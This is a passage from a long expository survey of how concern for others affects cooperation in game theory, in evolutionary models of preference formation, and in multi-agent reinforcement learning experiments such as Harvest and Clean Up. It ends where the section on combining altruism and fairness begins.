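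Where no court can enforce a promise, people may still keep it for the sake of future dealings. Schelling suggested creating future dealings by dividing one large exchange into many small ones. If two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars provided the other does, each may fear that the other will cheat. If they give $10,000 at a time, neither risks more than one instalment. Strictly selfish players who know which instalment is the last would still cheat on it and, by the earlier reasoning, on all the others, but the first instalment puts so little money at risk that people may well take the chance.

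### When people who care still fail

Selfish players can cooperate if they will interact again or can make binding commitments. Players who value each other's payoffs as much as their own can still fail to cooperate. The table shows the stag hunt for two such players.

| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 8, 8 | 3, 3 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |

If Bob hunts hare, Ann gets a utility of 6 by doing the same and only 3 by hunting stag, because she would go hungry without helping him. Both hunting hare is therefore still an equilibrium. But concern lowers how likely Bob must be to hunt stag before Ann prefers to join him. If each puts a weight r on the other's payoff, she prefers stag when she thinks that chance is above 3/(4 + 4r). This cutoff is 3/4 for selfish hunters (r = 0) and 3/8 for Ann and Bob (r = 1), and it stays above zero however large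 r is.

In the meeting game, equal concern removes the conflict, because meeting at either the café or the park is then worth 3 to each player. But they still have to choose the same place, and if they choose at random they miss each other half the time.

If Ann and Bob each care only about the other, they still disagree, but with their preferences swapped. Ann now prefers the park because Bob likes it, and Bob prefers the café because Ann does. If each goes to the other's favourite place, they miss each other. Both would do better to predict where the other will go, but their concern does not help them do that.

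### Focal points

Schelling thought that people often solve this problem by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. He tested the idea by asking people to match each other's answers without communicating, though he admitted that his sample was unscientific.

| Task | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 of 42 chose heads |
| Choose one of six numbers, beginning with 7, 100 and 13 | 37 of 41 chose one of these three, with 7 slightly ahead of 100 |
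| Divide $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 made equal piles |
| Name any positive number | Two fifths chose 1 |
| Name any sum of money | 12 of 41 chose $1,000,000 |
| Choose a place and a time to meet in New York | A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon |

Focal points also work when interests conflict. In a version of the meeting game, the first player got $3 and the second $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. Of the 22 people who would gain more from heads, 16 chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who would gain less. Random pairs from these two groups would match 58% of the time. Those favoured by heads would average $1.66, while the others would average $1.25, the same as if everyone had tossed coins. The disadvantaged players were still right to choose heads, because given what the others did, it earned them an average of $1.45, compared with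 $0.82 for tails.

In another task, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order. The player whose letter came first would get $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Of 40 people, 33 used alphabetical order, including 14 of the 16 whose own letter was C.

A focal point can depend on how someone presents the problem. When Schelling's respondents had to divide a $25 tax between two people with incomes of $100 and $150, most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split. He concluded that part of the skill in bargaining is shaping the problem before the talks begin. The answers also depend on what people have in common. Many of his respondents chose Grand Central as a place to meet in New York, and they lived in New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive there.

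Myerson uses focal points to explain how ideas of justice can guide people who have no wish to be just. Two people can each claim a valuable object or leave it to the other. A lone claimant gets 99, two claimants fight and lose 1 each, and someone who does not claim gets nothing. In one equilibrium only the first person claims, and in another only the second does. In a third, each claims with 99% probability and gains nothing on average. If both believe the object rightfully belongs to the first person, the second does best to leave it alone, since claiming it would start a fight. Shared beliefs about ownership can therefore partly replace concern for others in preventing fights, though they may favour one person every time.

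### Communication

Players who care fully about each other can solve either game by talking. If Ann says she is going to the café, Bob has no reason to doubt her, because they want the same thing.

Selfish players may have less reason to believe each other than players who care about each other. Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011), in *Mutual support in games*, discuss a stag hunt that they name after the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. If the players differ, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter nothing. A selfish player who intends to hunt hare would like the other to hunt stag, since she would then get 8 instead of 7. She would therefore announce that she was hunting stag whatever she planned, so the other player learns nothing from her announcement. If she values his payoff as much as her own, she compares their total payoffs,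 which are 8 if they differ and 14 if both hunt hare. She no longer gains by misleading him, so he can believe her, although concern alone does not coordinate their choices.

When interests conflict, being unreachable can be an advantage. Schelling asked people to imagine two parachutists who have to find each other but dislike walking. In one version, only one parachutist knew where the other had landed. Most people in the role of the one who didn't know stayed where they were, and almost all of those in the role of the one who knew walked the whole way. A parachutist whose radio can send but not receive has a similar advantage, because she can announce that she will wait where she is and nobody can argue with her.

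### Asking what "we" should do

Coordination can be hard for game theory to explain even when one outcome is clearly best for everyone. In the game Hi-Lo, two players, Ann and Bob, get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low and nothing if they differ. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are equilibria, even though High seems the obvious choice. Ann has reason to choose High only if she expects Bob to, and the same is true of him. If they valued each other's payoffs as their own, every payoff would double, and both equilibria would remain.

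Colman and colleagues explain why Ann cannot justify choosing High by assuming that Bob is equally likely to choose either option. If this reasoning were sound, Bob could predict her choice and would certainly choose High too, so her assumption would be false.

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory of team reasoning, in which Ann asks what "we" should do rather than what she should do given what Bob will do. She finds the combination of actions that is best for the group and plays her part in it. In Hi-Lo, she chooses High. If the group's aim is the highest total payoff, she hunts stag in the stag hunt and cooperates in the example dilemma.

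Team reasoning works only if the others use it too. A lone team reasoner gets nothing in the dilemma if her partner defects, or in the stag hunt if he hunts hare. Colman and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people reason like this quite often. They also acknowledge that the theory can't be used to choose between combinations that are equally good. In the meeting game, meeting at either place gives a total of 3, so Ann can't work out where to go just from knowing that "we should meet".

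Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, studies a stricter form of the idea, in which each player chooses the action that would be best if everyone chose it. If there are several such actions and players pick among them at random, the loss can grow quickly with group size. With two equally good actions, payoffs fall in the worst case by a factor of 2 for two players and 512 for ten.

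Istrate's remedy is a coin toss that everyone can see. Ann and Bob would first have to agree on a rule, such as meeting at the café on heads and at the park on tails. They would then always meet, and each would average 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

### Berge equilibrium

Colman and colleagues also examine the Berge equilibrium, which Claude Berge introduced in 1957. In a Berge equilibrium, the other players cannot raise any given player's payoff by changing their actions, whereas in a Nash equilibrium no player can raise her own payoff by changing hers. With two players, one can find the Berge equilibria by swapping their payoffs and looking for Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. The concept therefore describes two people who each care only about the other's payoff.

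Mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium of the example dilemma. When Ann cooperates, Bob maximizes her payoff by cooperating too, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Mutual defection is not a Berge equilibrium because Bob could raise Ann's payoff from 1 to 5 by cooperating.

People sometimes choose what is best for the other player, as Berge equilibrium assumes. In a 2001 experiment by Daniel Batson and Nadia Ahmad, participants played a single prisoner's dilemma after learning that the other player had already defected. Nobody in the control group cooperated, but 45% cooperated after the researchers led them to feel empathy for the other player, who had recently been through a painful break-up. But as a general account, Berge equilibrium predicts too much cooperation, because it implies that everyone cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma.

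Berge equilibrium also does not always solve coordination problems. In Aumann's stag hunt, both hunting stag is the only Berge equilibrium, because a hare hunter does better when her partner hunts stag. In the stag hunt used here, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever her partner does, so both hunting hare is also a Berge equilibrium. Hi-Lo and the meeting game each have two Berge equilibria, which are the same two outcomes that are Nash equilibria.

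Some games have no Berge equilibrium. Colman and colleagues give an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard in which two housemates each paint their bedroom white or yellow. One wants the rooms to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them would always be happier if the other repainted.

In other games, the only Berge equilibrium is bad for everyone. Suppose each player can give up 2 to raise the other's payoff by 1. If neither does so, both have 3. People who care only about each other will both do it and end up with 2. Konstantin Vaisman proposed excluding such cases by requiring that each player get at least as much as she could guarantee herself alone. Each player here can guarantee herself 3, so this condition rules out the bad outcome, but no Berge equilibrium of the game satisfies it.

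### Disagreement about which outcome is best

Players who care about everyone may still disagree about what is best for everyone. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, two people get 4 and 1 if both choose a Bach concert, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the higher total, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky is better for the person who gets less. Deciding by a coin toss that both can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes the product of their payoffs, a criterion Nash proposed for bargaining. Maximizing the total, the lower payoff, and the product are all impartial principles, but if each player acts on a different one, they may end up with nothing.

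To see how this affects AI agents, Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play together, as might happen if two companies built their own negotiating systems. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents usually cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In games with several competing cooperative outcomes, they did slightly worse with these partners when both followed the same principle and much worse when the two followed different principles. In a game where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for defection and punished it.

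The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. An agent that noticed its partner following another principle on the list would pick again at random from the list instead of punishing its partner. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. But an agent that will accept either of two principles ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. The experiments were simpler than real bargaining because they had only two players, the agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers supplied the principles.

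In an overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering, lists several ways advanced AI systems could come into serious conflict, including incompatible commitments, mistaken beliefs about an opponent's resolve, an inability to make binding agreements and false alarms about defection. All of these could cause conflict even between systems that faithfully serve their users. The center acknowledges that some people disagree with its concern, and that very capable systems will often find ways to cooperate because it is useful to them. But it argues that intelligence may not be enough, since an agent often has too little evidence to tell how another will behave, and the other may have reasons to hide it.

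The Center suggests that AI developers agree beforehand on how their systems will choose among possible bargains. It also suggests limiting the damage when commitments clash. An agent could adopt a harmless extra goal, such as keeping a certain button from being pressed, and respond to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against what it really values. Then, if one side has committed to carrying out its threats and the other to never giving in, the clash ends with a pressed button. Caspar Oesterheld developed a more general version, which requires the agents to be transparent to each other. The Center says researchers do not yet understand such methods well enough to know how promising they are.

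## Would concern for others survive selection?

Selfish people were a minority in every general-population sample that Fehr and Charness collected. This is puzzling because a person who gives up money to help or hurt a stranger ends up with less than she could have had. If people with higher material payoffs raise more children, or if others copy whoever does best, the preferences behind such sacrifices ought to die out.

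Economists study this puzzle with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992. People start with different utility functions and play an equilibrium in which each person chooses actions to maximise their utility. Selection acts only on the resulting material payoffs, so preferences that bring higher material payoffs become more common in the next generation.

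Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, review this work by asking whether a preference is evolutionarily stable, meaning that the people who have it earn more than any small group of newcomers with a different one. When nobody's actions affect anyone else, as in the two gardens, a preference that changes behaviour can only reduce its owner's earnings. In a game, it may also increase them. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) lists two main ways this can happen: others may treat her differently because of her preference, or she may be more likely to meet people who share it.

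### A preference as a commitment

Alger and Weibull illustrate the effect on others with a hawk-dove game, in which two people want the same thing and each can be aggressive or yield.

| | Bob is aggressive | Bob yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is aggressive** | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **Ann yields** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Two selfish players are each aggressive with probability 2/3 in the symmetric equilibrium, and each earns 2/3 on average. Now suppose Ann is spiteful and puts a weight of −1/2 on Bob's payoff. When Bob is aggressive, she gets a utility of −0.5 from being aggressive and −2 from yielding. When Bob yields, she gets 4 from being aggressive and 1 from yielding. Aggression is therefore dominant for her, as it is for anyone with a weight below −1/5. If Bob is selfish and knows this, he yields, and Ann earns 4.

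Her spite works like the commitments Schelling described. She does not have to bind herself to fight, because everyone can see that she would want to.

If Bob cannot see what Ann wants, he is aggressive with probability 2/3, as he is with anyone else. Her constant aggression then earns her 4 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, the same as a selfish player. In a large population with random matching, hidden preferences never give rare newcomers an advantage over selfish players. The newcomers almost always meet selfish players, who cannot react to preferences they do not see. The newcomers can therefore do no better than a best response to selfish play, which selfish players already choose.

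Visible spite does not take over completely either, because two spiteful players fight and lose 1 each. The two types earn the same when 10/13 of the population, or 77%, is spiteful. Players then earn about 0.15 on average, compared with 0.67 when everyone was selfish.

### When does selection favour altruism, and when spite?

In hawk-dove, aggression by one player makes the other back off. In other games a person who does more leads others to do more as well, and then visible kindness can pay. A game that Helmut Bester and Güth analysed in 1998 covers both cases. Ann chooses an effort x and Bob an effort y. Her material payoff is

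x × (3 − x + e × y),

and his is the same with x and y exchanged. If e is positive, Bob's effort helps Ann and makes her own effort more worthwhile. If it is negative, his effort hurts her and makes hers less worthwhile. For values of e from −2 up to 1, leaving out 0, Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that the only stable weight on the other's payoff is e/(2 − e), provided that everyone can see everyone else's weight. The table shows material payoffs for two values of e.

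| | e = 1/2 | e = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight on the other's payoff | 1/3 | −1/5 |
| Two selfish players, each | 4.000 | 1.440 |
| Player with the stable weight, facing a selfish player who sees it | 4.017 | 1.446 |
| That selfish player | 4.184 | 1.402 |
| Player with the stable weight, facing a selfish player who does not see it | 3.972 | 1.436 |
| Two players with the stable weight, each | 4.219 | 1.406 |

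When e is 1/2, the altruist works harder than a selfish person would. Her partner responds by working harder too, which leaves her better off than if she were selfish. The partner gains even more than she does, but altruism can still spread because, while altruists are rare, selfish people nearly always meet each other. They earn 4.000, while altruists earn 4.017. When e is −1/2, a spiteful player does more of the harmful activity and her partner does less. If the preference is hidden, the partner does not respond, and both altruism and spite lower the player's own payoff.

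Alger and Weibull found the same pattern in a wider class of games. Selection favours altruism when more effort by one player raises the gain from extra effort by the other, and spite when it lowers that gain. If it does neither, selfishness is stable. They suggest that communities that hunted big game, where each hunter's effort makes the others' effort more valuable, may have evolved more altruism than communities that gathered scarce berries.

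The same reasoning applies to firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. In 1987, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed that an owner can raise profits by paying the manager partly for sales, as long as the rival knows about the contract. The manager then produces more and the rival produces less. Alger and Weibull use this result to question Milton Friedman's claim that firms must behave roughly as profit maximisers to stay in business.

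In the example dilemma, visible altruism does not help the altruist, because a selfish partner exploits it. Altruism does better in the 4-3-2-0 dilemma. With a weight of 1/2, Ann defects against a selfish player and gets 2, just as a selfish person would. But when she meets someone like herself, they can both cooperate and get 3. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, call such people conditional cooperators. In their simulations, a lone defector got 5, and cooperation evolved when mutual cooperation gave each player more than 4. The same threshold applies to the example dilemma if its other payoffs stay fixed. Intermediate weights produce conditional cooperators when mutual cooperation gives more than 4, and the incentives of Chicken when it gives less.

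### Caring about relative payoff

*Interdependent Preference Formation* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) compares selfish players with players who care about both their own material payoff and its ratio to the group's average, in groups that harvest a common resource such as a fishery. In every equilibrium, the players who care about relative payoff earn strictly more than the selfish ones, whatever the mix of the two types.

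In their two-person example, a player's material payoff is her effort multiplied by one minus the total effort. Two selfish players each choose an effort of 0.33. A player who cares about relative payoff chooses 0.41 against a selfish player, who cuts back to 0.29. Solving the example for every pair gives these material payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Bob is selfish | Bob cares about relative payoff |
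|---|---|---|
| **Ann is selfish** | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.086, 0.121 |
| **Ann cares about relative payoff** | 0.121, 0.086 | 0.094, 0.094 |

This table is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player earns more by caring about relative payoff, whichever type the other player is, but two players who both care about it earn less than two selfish players.

Players who care about relative payoff also do better than selfish players in public-goods games, where they contribute less and leave more of the cost to others. If people inherit their parents' preferences and those who earn more have more surviving children, selfish players eventually disappear from both kinds of game, even though this may leave everyone poorer. Koçkesen and colleagues also considered parents who choose their children's preferences and foresee the consequences. In simulations of the harvesting game with groups of up to 100, even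 a selfish parent did best to raise a child who cared about relative payoff.

These results assume that players know each other's preferences, which Koçkesen and colleagues acknowledged was problematic. In small populations, however, a person can gain from harming others even if nobody knows her preferences. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler showed this with a small ultimatum game. Suppose that pairs of people divide 2 units, and each person plays once as proposer and once as responder. Everyone offers 0.1 and keeps 1.9, and only one person, Ann, refuses such offers. She loses 0.1 by refusing. But in a population of N, each of the others has a 1 in N − 1 chance of proposing to her and losing 1.9, a risk Ann avoids because she never proposes to herself. She earns more than the others do on average if 1.9/(N − 1) is greater than 0.1, so N must be below 20.

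Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo later showed that for a broad class of games with hidden preferences, selfishness is stable once the population is large enough. Huck and Oechssler's example could therefore explain why people refuse unfair offers if this tendency evolved in small bands, but not in large populations.

### Can others see what a person cares about?

If a visible preference for cooperation is advantageous, seeming cooperative and then defecting should be even more advantageous. Heller and Mohlin (2020), in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, raise this objection to much of the earlier work. In their model, the abilities to deceive and to detect deception evolve together with preferences.

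The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions make preferences hard to fake, because people cannot easily control their anger or blushing. Repeated dealings may also reveal what someone wants, though they give that person more reason to mislead others. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that when people always see each other's preferences and any preference can arise, play can survive only if it gives a pair of the same type the highest possible payoff. When preferences are completely hidden, people must play an equilibrium of the material game. The first finding holds approximately when preferences are almost always visible, and the second when they are almost always hidden, but researchers know less about the cases in between.

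The first finding is a problem for the altruists in the effort game. With e = 1/2, two people with the stable weight of 1/3 each choose an effort of 2.25 and earn 4.22, but they would each earn 4.50 if both chose 3. Newcomers could choose 2.25 against the existing altruists and 3 with each other, and so earn more than the altruists. Biologists and economists call this a secret handshake. Possajennikov rules it out by allowing only preferences with a fixed weight on the other's payoff.

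Visible commitments can also work against the people who value them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models moral AI as a commitment that others can observe. Conditional cooperators value this commitment, but it exposes them to exploitation by selfish people. Once conditional cooperators are common enough in the model, selfish people earn more in every equilibrium. Using moral AI would then gradually reduce the number of people who want it.

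### When like meets like

Helping can also spread if helpers tend to help each other, even when nobody can recognise a helper. The best-known case is kin selection. Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers give up c so that a sibling gains b. A carrier's sibling also carries the gene with probability 1/2. Carriers lose c by helping and gain b/2 on average from their siblings' help, while almost everyone else neither gives nor receives help. The gene spreads if b/2 is greater than c.

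In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton published the general rule that helping spreads when relatedness, r, multiplied by the benefit to the recipient is greater than the loss to the helper. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A person who follows Hamilton's rule acts as if she put weight r on her relative's payoff.

The same logic applies without family ties whenever people tend to interact with others of their own type, for example because they live near each other or learned from the same teacher. The index of assortativity measures this tendency as the probability that someone of a rare type meets another person of that type. It is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when they meet only their own type.

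In 2013, Alger and Weibull asked which preference survives under such matching if preferences are hidden. They considered all continuous utility functions instead of assuming some form of altruism. The one that stood out was

(1 − k) × her payoff + k × her payoff if the other did the same as she does.

They called a person with this utility *homo moralis* and k her degree of morality. With k = 0 she is selfish. With k = 1 she follows a version of Immanuel Kant's principle and chooses what would be best if everyone chose it, as in the rule Istrate studied. Selection favours the k that equals the index of assortativity. (*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gives this utility to language models.)

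Suppose a rare newcomer behaves differently from everyone else. With probability k she meets someone who behaves as she does, and otherwise she meets one of the existing population, so the formula above gives her average payoff. A population of *homo moralis* already plays a strategy that maximises this formula, so a newcomer who acts differently cannot earn more.

In the example dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator gives *homo moralis* a utility of 3, while defecting gives 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k. She therefore cooperates if k is at least 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating gives 3k and defecting gives 1, so she cooperates if k is at least 1/3. The same thresholds determine whether cooperation persists or spreads. When k is above 1/2, rare defectors earn less than the cooperators around them, and when k is above 1/3, rare cooperators earn more than the defectors around them. The weights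 at which an altruist would cooperate in these two cases were 2/3 and 1/4.

The difference between altruism and Kantian morality is greater in the stag hunt. Two hunters who value each other's payoffs as much as their own can still both hunt hare. A Kantian hunter with k above 3/4 hunts stag even if she expects the other to hunt hare, because 4k is then greater than 3. But when each person chooses whether to give up c so that the other gets b, *homo moralis* helps if k × b is greater than c, and so does an altruist with a weight of k, so we cannot tell from people's behaviour in such exchanges which of the two preferences they have.

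If preferences are visible and players also tend to meet others with similar preferences, the two effects combine. The table shows which preferences are stable in a large population in each case. When preferences are visible, it covers only those that put a fixed weight on the other player's payoff.

| | People meet at random | Like meets like |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden preferences** | Selfishness | *Homo moralis*, with k equal to the index of assortativity |
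| **Visible preferences, one player's effort encourages the other's** | Altruism | A weight above the index |
| **Visible preferences, one player's effort discourages the other's** | Spite | A weight below the index |

The environment also affects how much siblings care about each other. Alger and Weibull modelled adult siblings who work to produce food and can share it if one of them has bad luck. The stable degree of altruism was lower in harsher environments, even though sharing saves more lives there. People in harsh environments work harder, so a slightly less generous sibling can count on help when she needs it.

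The *homo moralis* result depends on how people meet. If matching is random, k is 0, and selfishness is stable again. The result therefore explains concern within families and close communities better than kindness to anonymous strangers in a laboratory, unless people in the laboratory act on preferences that evolved among neighbours.

People also choose their partners. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let people leave one partner for another when both they and the new partner would gain. If people can see each other's preferences, a type can succeed by first seeking the highest total payoff for the pair and then as much as possible for itself. If preferences are hidden, that type can lose out. A different type does at least as well as any rival in both cases. Its members maximise the total payoff but get utility only from dealing with their own kind, and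 they end up matched with one another without anyone arranging it. In this model, the concern for others that survives extends only to people of the same type.

### The cost of complicated strategies

Models in which players can see each other's preferences usually assume that everyone calculates an equilibrium for each opponent. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a Center on Long-Term Risk paper by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, also lets players commit to a fixed action and ignore the other player's preferences.

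In the effort game with e = 1/2, Ann's altruism survives because she adjusts her effort to Bob's. When both are altruists with a weight of 1/3, each chooses 2.25 and earns 4.22. If Bob always chose 2.06 and Ann stayed at 2.25, he would earn 4.25. But Ann sees that he is working less and lowers her effort to 2.19, so he earns only 4.19.

A person who always chooses an effort of 2.25 earns just as much among altruists as the altruists do. If calculating lowers payoffs even slightly, she earns more than they do and her strategy spreads. But people who always choose 2.25 do not react to other players, so someone who always chooses 2.06 can exploit them. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for a single game, the only stable strategy is then to always choose an effort of 2, as selfish players would, so concern for others does not survive.

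The result can change when people play many different games. A person with fixed actions has to learn a separate action for each game, while an altruist can put the same weight on others' payoffs in all of them. *Smart Transformations* (2015) had already studied which ways of transforming payoffs do best across a class of games instead of in just one. DiGiovanni and colleagues add a penalty for storing each separate action or weight.

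In simulations of 30 rounds, each population of ten players faced two versions of the effort game with different values of e. In most rounds, a player switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population. When the penalty for storage was large enough, the population usually settled on a fixed weight for the other player's payoff. The weight was positive when the players' efforts helped each other, negative when they did harm, and close to zero when these effects were weak. Altruism survived when e was 0.5 in half the games and −0.5 in the other half.

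A few games with strong effects could determine which preferences survived. When one game had an e of −0.75 and the other 0.05, players became spiteful even if they rarely played the harmful game. Once it made up about a tenth of their games, playing it more often hardly changed how spiteful they were. When nine in ten games were harmful, the surviving preferences produced nearly the lowest total payoffs in the simulations.

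The paper also argues that complexity costs can prevent the secret handshake. A newcomer who treats her own type differently from everyone else needs a more complicated strategy than someone who always chooses the same action. If that complexity lowers her payoff even slightly, she earns less than the existing population while she is rare. Inefficient behaviour can therefore last longer than Dekel and colleagues' result suggests.

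The simulations show that concern for others can survive these costs, but not that it is likely to. The researchers set the storage cost at 100 to 200 times the cost of calculating, about the lowest level at which calculating players reliably took over. They concede that this may seem unrealistically large, but suggest that learning a new rule for every situation could cost much more than developing a general ability to calculate, which a person needs to do only once.

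DiGiovanni and colleagues think their model may also apply to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which resembles selection because it makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. Developers also often penalise complicated strategies during training, and some researchers believe that neural networks tend to learn simple functions anyway. The paper therefore suggests that agents trained together on many different tasks may develop altruism or spite without anyone intending it, if the tasks satisfy the model's assumptions. The paper does not test this on trained agents. Its model assumes that each player knows the other's preferences, while agents in training may have to infer them from behaviour. If they cannot, an agent's altruism or spite will not change how others treat it, so the agent will lack the advantage that made such preferences spread in the model.

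## What happens when learning agents are given concern for others?

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggested that training might unintentionally make AI agents altruistic or spiteful. Other researchers deliberately build concern for others into learning agents and study how these agents behave in groups.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number called a reward at each step. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Training changes the policy so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. When several agents learn at once, each one's best policy depends on the others' behavior, which keeps changing as they learn.

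Researchers in this field adopted Schelling's classification of games. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) quoted his explanation of "mixed motive" and used his categories to sort earlier work. Go and the video game StarCraft II are games of pure conflict, while the card game Hanabi, whose players win or lose together, is one of pure common interest. Researchers had begun to train each agent with many different opponents or partners in both kinds of game, but in mixed-motive games they still mostly trained agents alongside copies of themselves or in fixed groups. Later that year, a survey by Dafoe and colleagues, which shared three authors with the paper, called for more research on mixed-motive games as part of cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people.

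### Dilemmas spread over many steps

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates by choosing a particular action, whereas agents in a sequential social dilemma have to discover, by trial and error, a policy for cooperating over many steps.

Most experiments use versions of Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the two apple-picking games in which Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, even if the apple is the last one in a Harvest patch and nothing will regrow there. Cleaning the river in Clean Up gives no reward and takes an agent away from the orchard. In most versions, agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from that of the agent it hits. An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, after which the game restarts.

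### Rewards that include other agents

Researchers give an agent concern for others by replacing its reward with a function of everyone's rewards. The agent learns to maximise this function, but the researchers still judge the result by the original rewards, which are the game's material payoffs.

The simplest function is Edgeworth's, which adds a fraction of the others' rewards to the agent's own. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer used a weighted sum of this kind in 2018 and found that it made agents more likely to reach the better equilibrium in stag hunts, as the theory suggests.

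Fehr and Schmidt's formula is harder to adapt, because rewards in these games arrive at different times. An agent that picks an apple gets 1 at that step while the others get 0, so it looks ahead even if it has picked the fewest apples so far. In 2018, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues dealt with this by comparing running totals that fade over time:

running total now = g × running total one step earlier + reward now,

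where g is a fraction below 1. At every step, the agent then receives

its reward − a × (how far others are ahead of it) − b × (how far it is ahead of others),

with both gaps measured between running totals and averaged over all the other agents. Suppose g is 0.9, Bob picks an apple at step 1 and Ann picks one at step 3. At step 3, Bob's total has faded to 0.81 and Ann's is 1, so she is ahead by only 0.19. Without running totals, she would be ahead by 1.

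Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games, Harvest and Clean Up. A dislike of being ahead of others led agents to share the work of cleaning in Clean Up. Agents in Harvest that disliked being behind had a reason to fire at those that took too much.

Later teams rebuilt these agents as a baseline and got mixed results. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found that five inequity-averse agents in Clean Up earned a total of 964 per episode, compared with 248 for five selfish ones. But in Harvest with seven agents, selfish groups earned 211 while inequity-averse groups averaged −1,935, and results varied enormously between training runs. In some groups the agents had almost stopped picking apples, and in others they were firing at each other. Firing lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, so even a mild dislike of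 being behind can make it worthwhile.

### Populations with mixed preferences

McKee and colleagues wanted to know whether agents do better when their social preferences differ. They gave each agent a target for how rewards should be divided, written as an angle like those in the circular test of social value orientation: 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. The agent maximises

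its reward − w × (the gap between the target angle and the actual angle),

where w sets how much the target matters. This differs from a fixed weight on others' rewards, because the angle depends only on how rewards are divided. An agent with a target of 45° pays no penalty if everyone gets 100, and none if everyone gets 1. McKee and colleagues compare such agents to inequity-averse ones.

Each population had 30 agents, and the researchers drew five at random for each episode, so an agent kept meeting different partners. For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, in which every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table shows the average total reward of a group and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

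| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Clean Up: total reward | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

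The uniform altruists earned a lot in total, but a few agents received most of it. Even when every agent wants the others to have the rewards, some agents have to collect them. In these populations, most agents worked for the group and a few specialised in picking apples, against their own targets. The problem resembles the meeting game between two people who each care only about the other. McKee and colleagues point out that Kelley and Thibaut noticed it in two-player games in 1978. If one person acts for the other's benefit, the other often does better by acting on her own payoffs than by being equally selfless.

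The researchers then compared the median agent's reward, which falls when a few agents take most of the total. In Harvest, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones; in Clean Up, it was 14.4 and 4.2. They concluded that diversity helped agents learn policies that work well with many different partners.

The evidence that diversity itself helps is weaker than these numbers suggest. The most successful mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and no uniform population had that target for comparison. They may have done well because 75° is a good target, which leads an agent to favour others but leaves it some reason to pick apples. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared at the same average only at 45°, where the mixed ones did slightly better in Harvest and both kinds earned almost nothing in Clean Up. Among mixed populations in Harvest with a high average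 target, those with a wider spread of targets had a somewhat higher median. The equivalent effect in Clean Up was not statistically significant.

McKee and colleagues also looked at behaviour within one successful mixed population for each game. In Harvest, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch alone and kept further away from other agents, which protected the patches from crowding. In Clean Up, agents with higher targets cleaned more and more often went to the river while apples were still in view. The preferences led agents to find the helpful behaviour that suited each game, although nobody had programmed it.

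### Combining altruism and fairness

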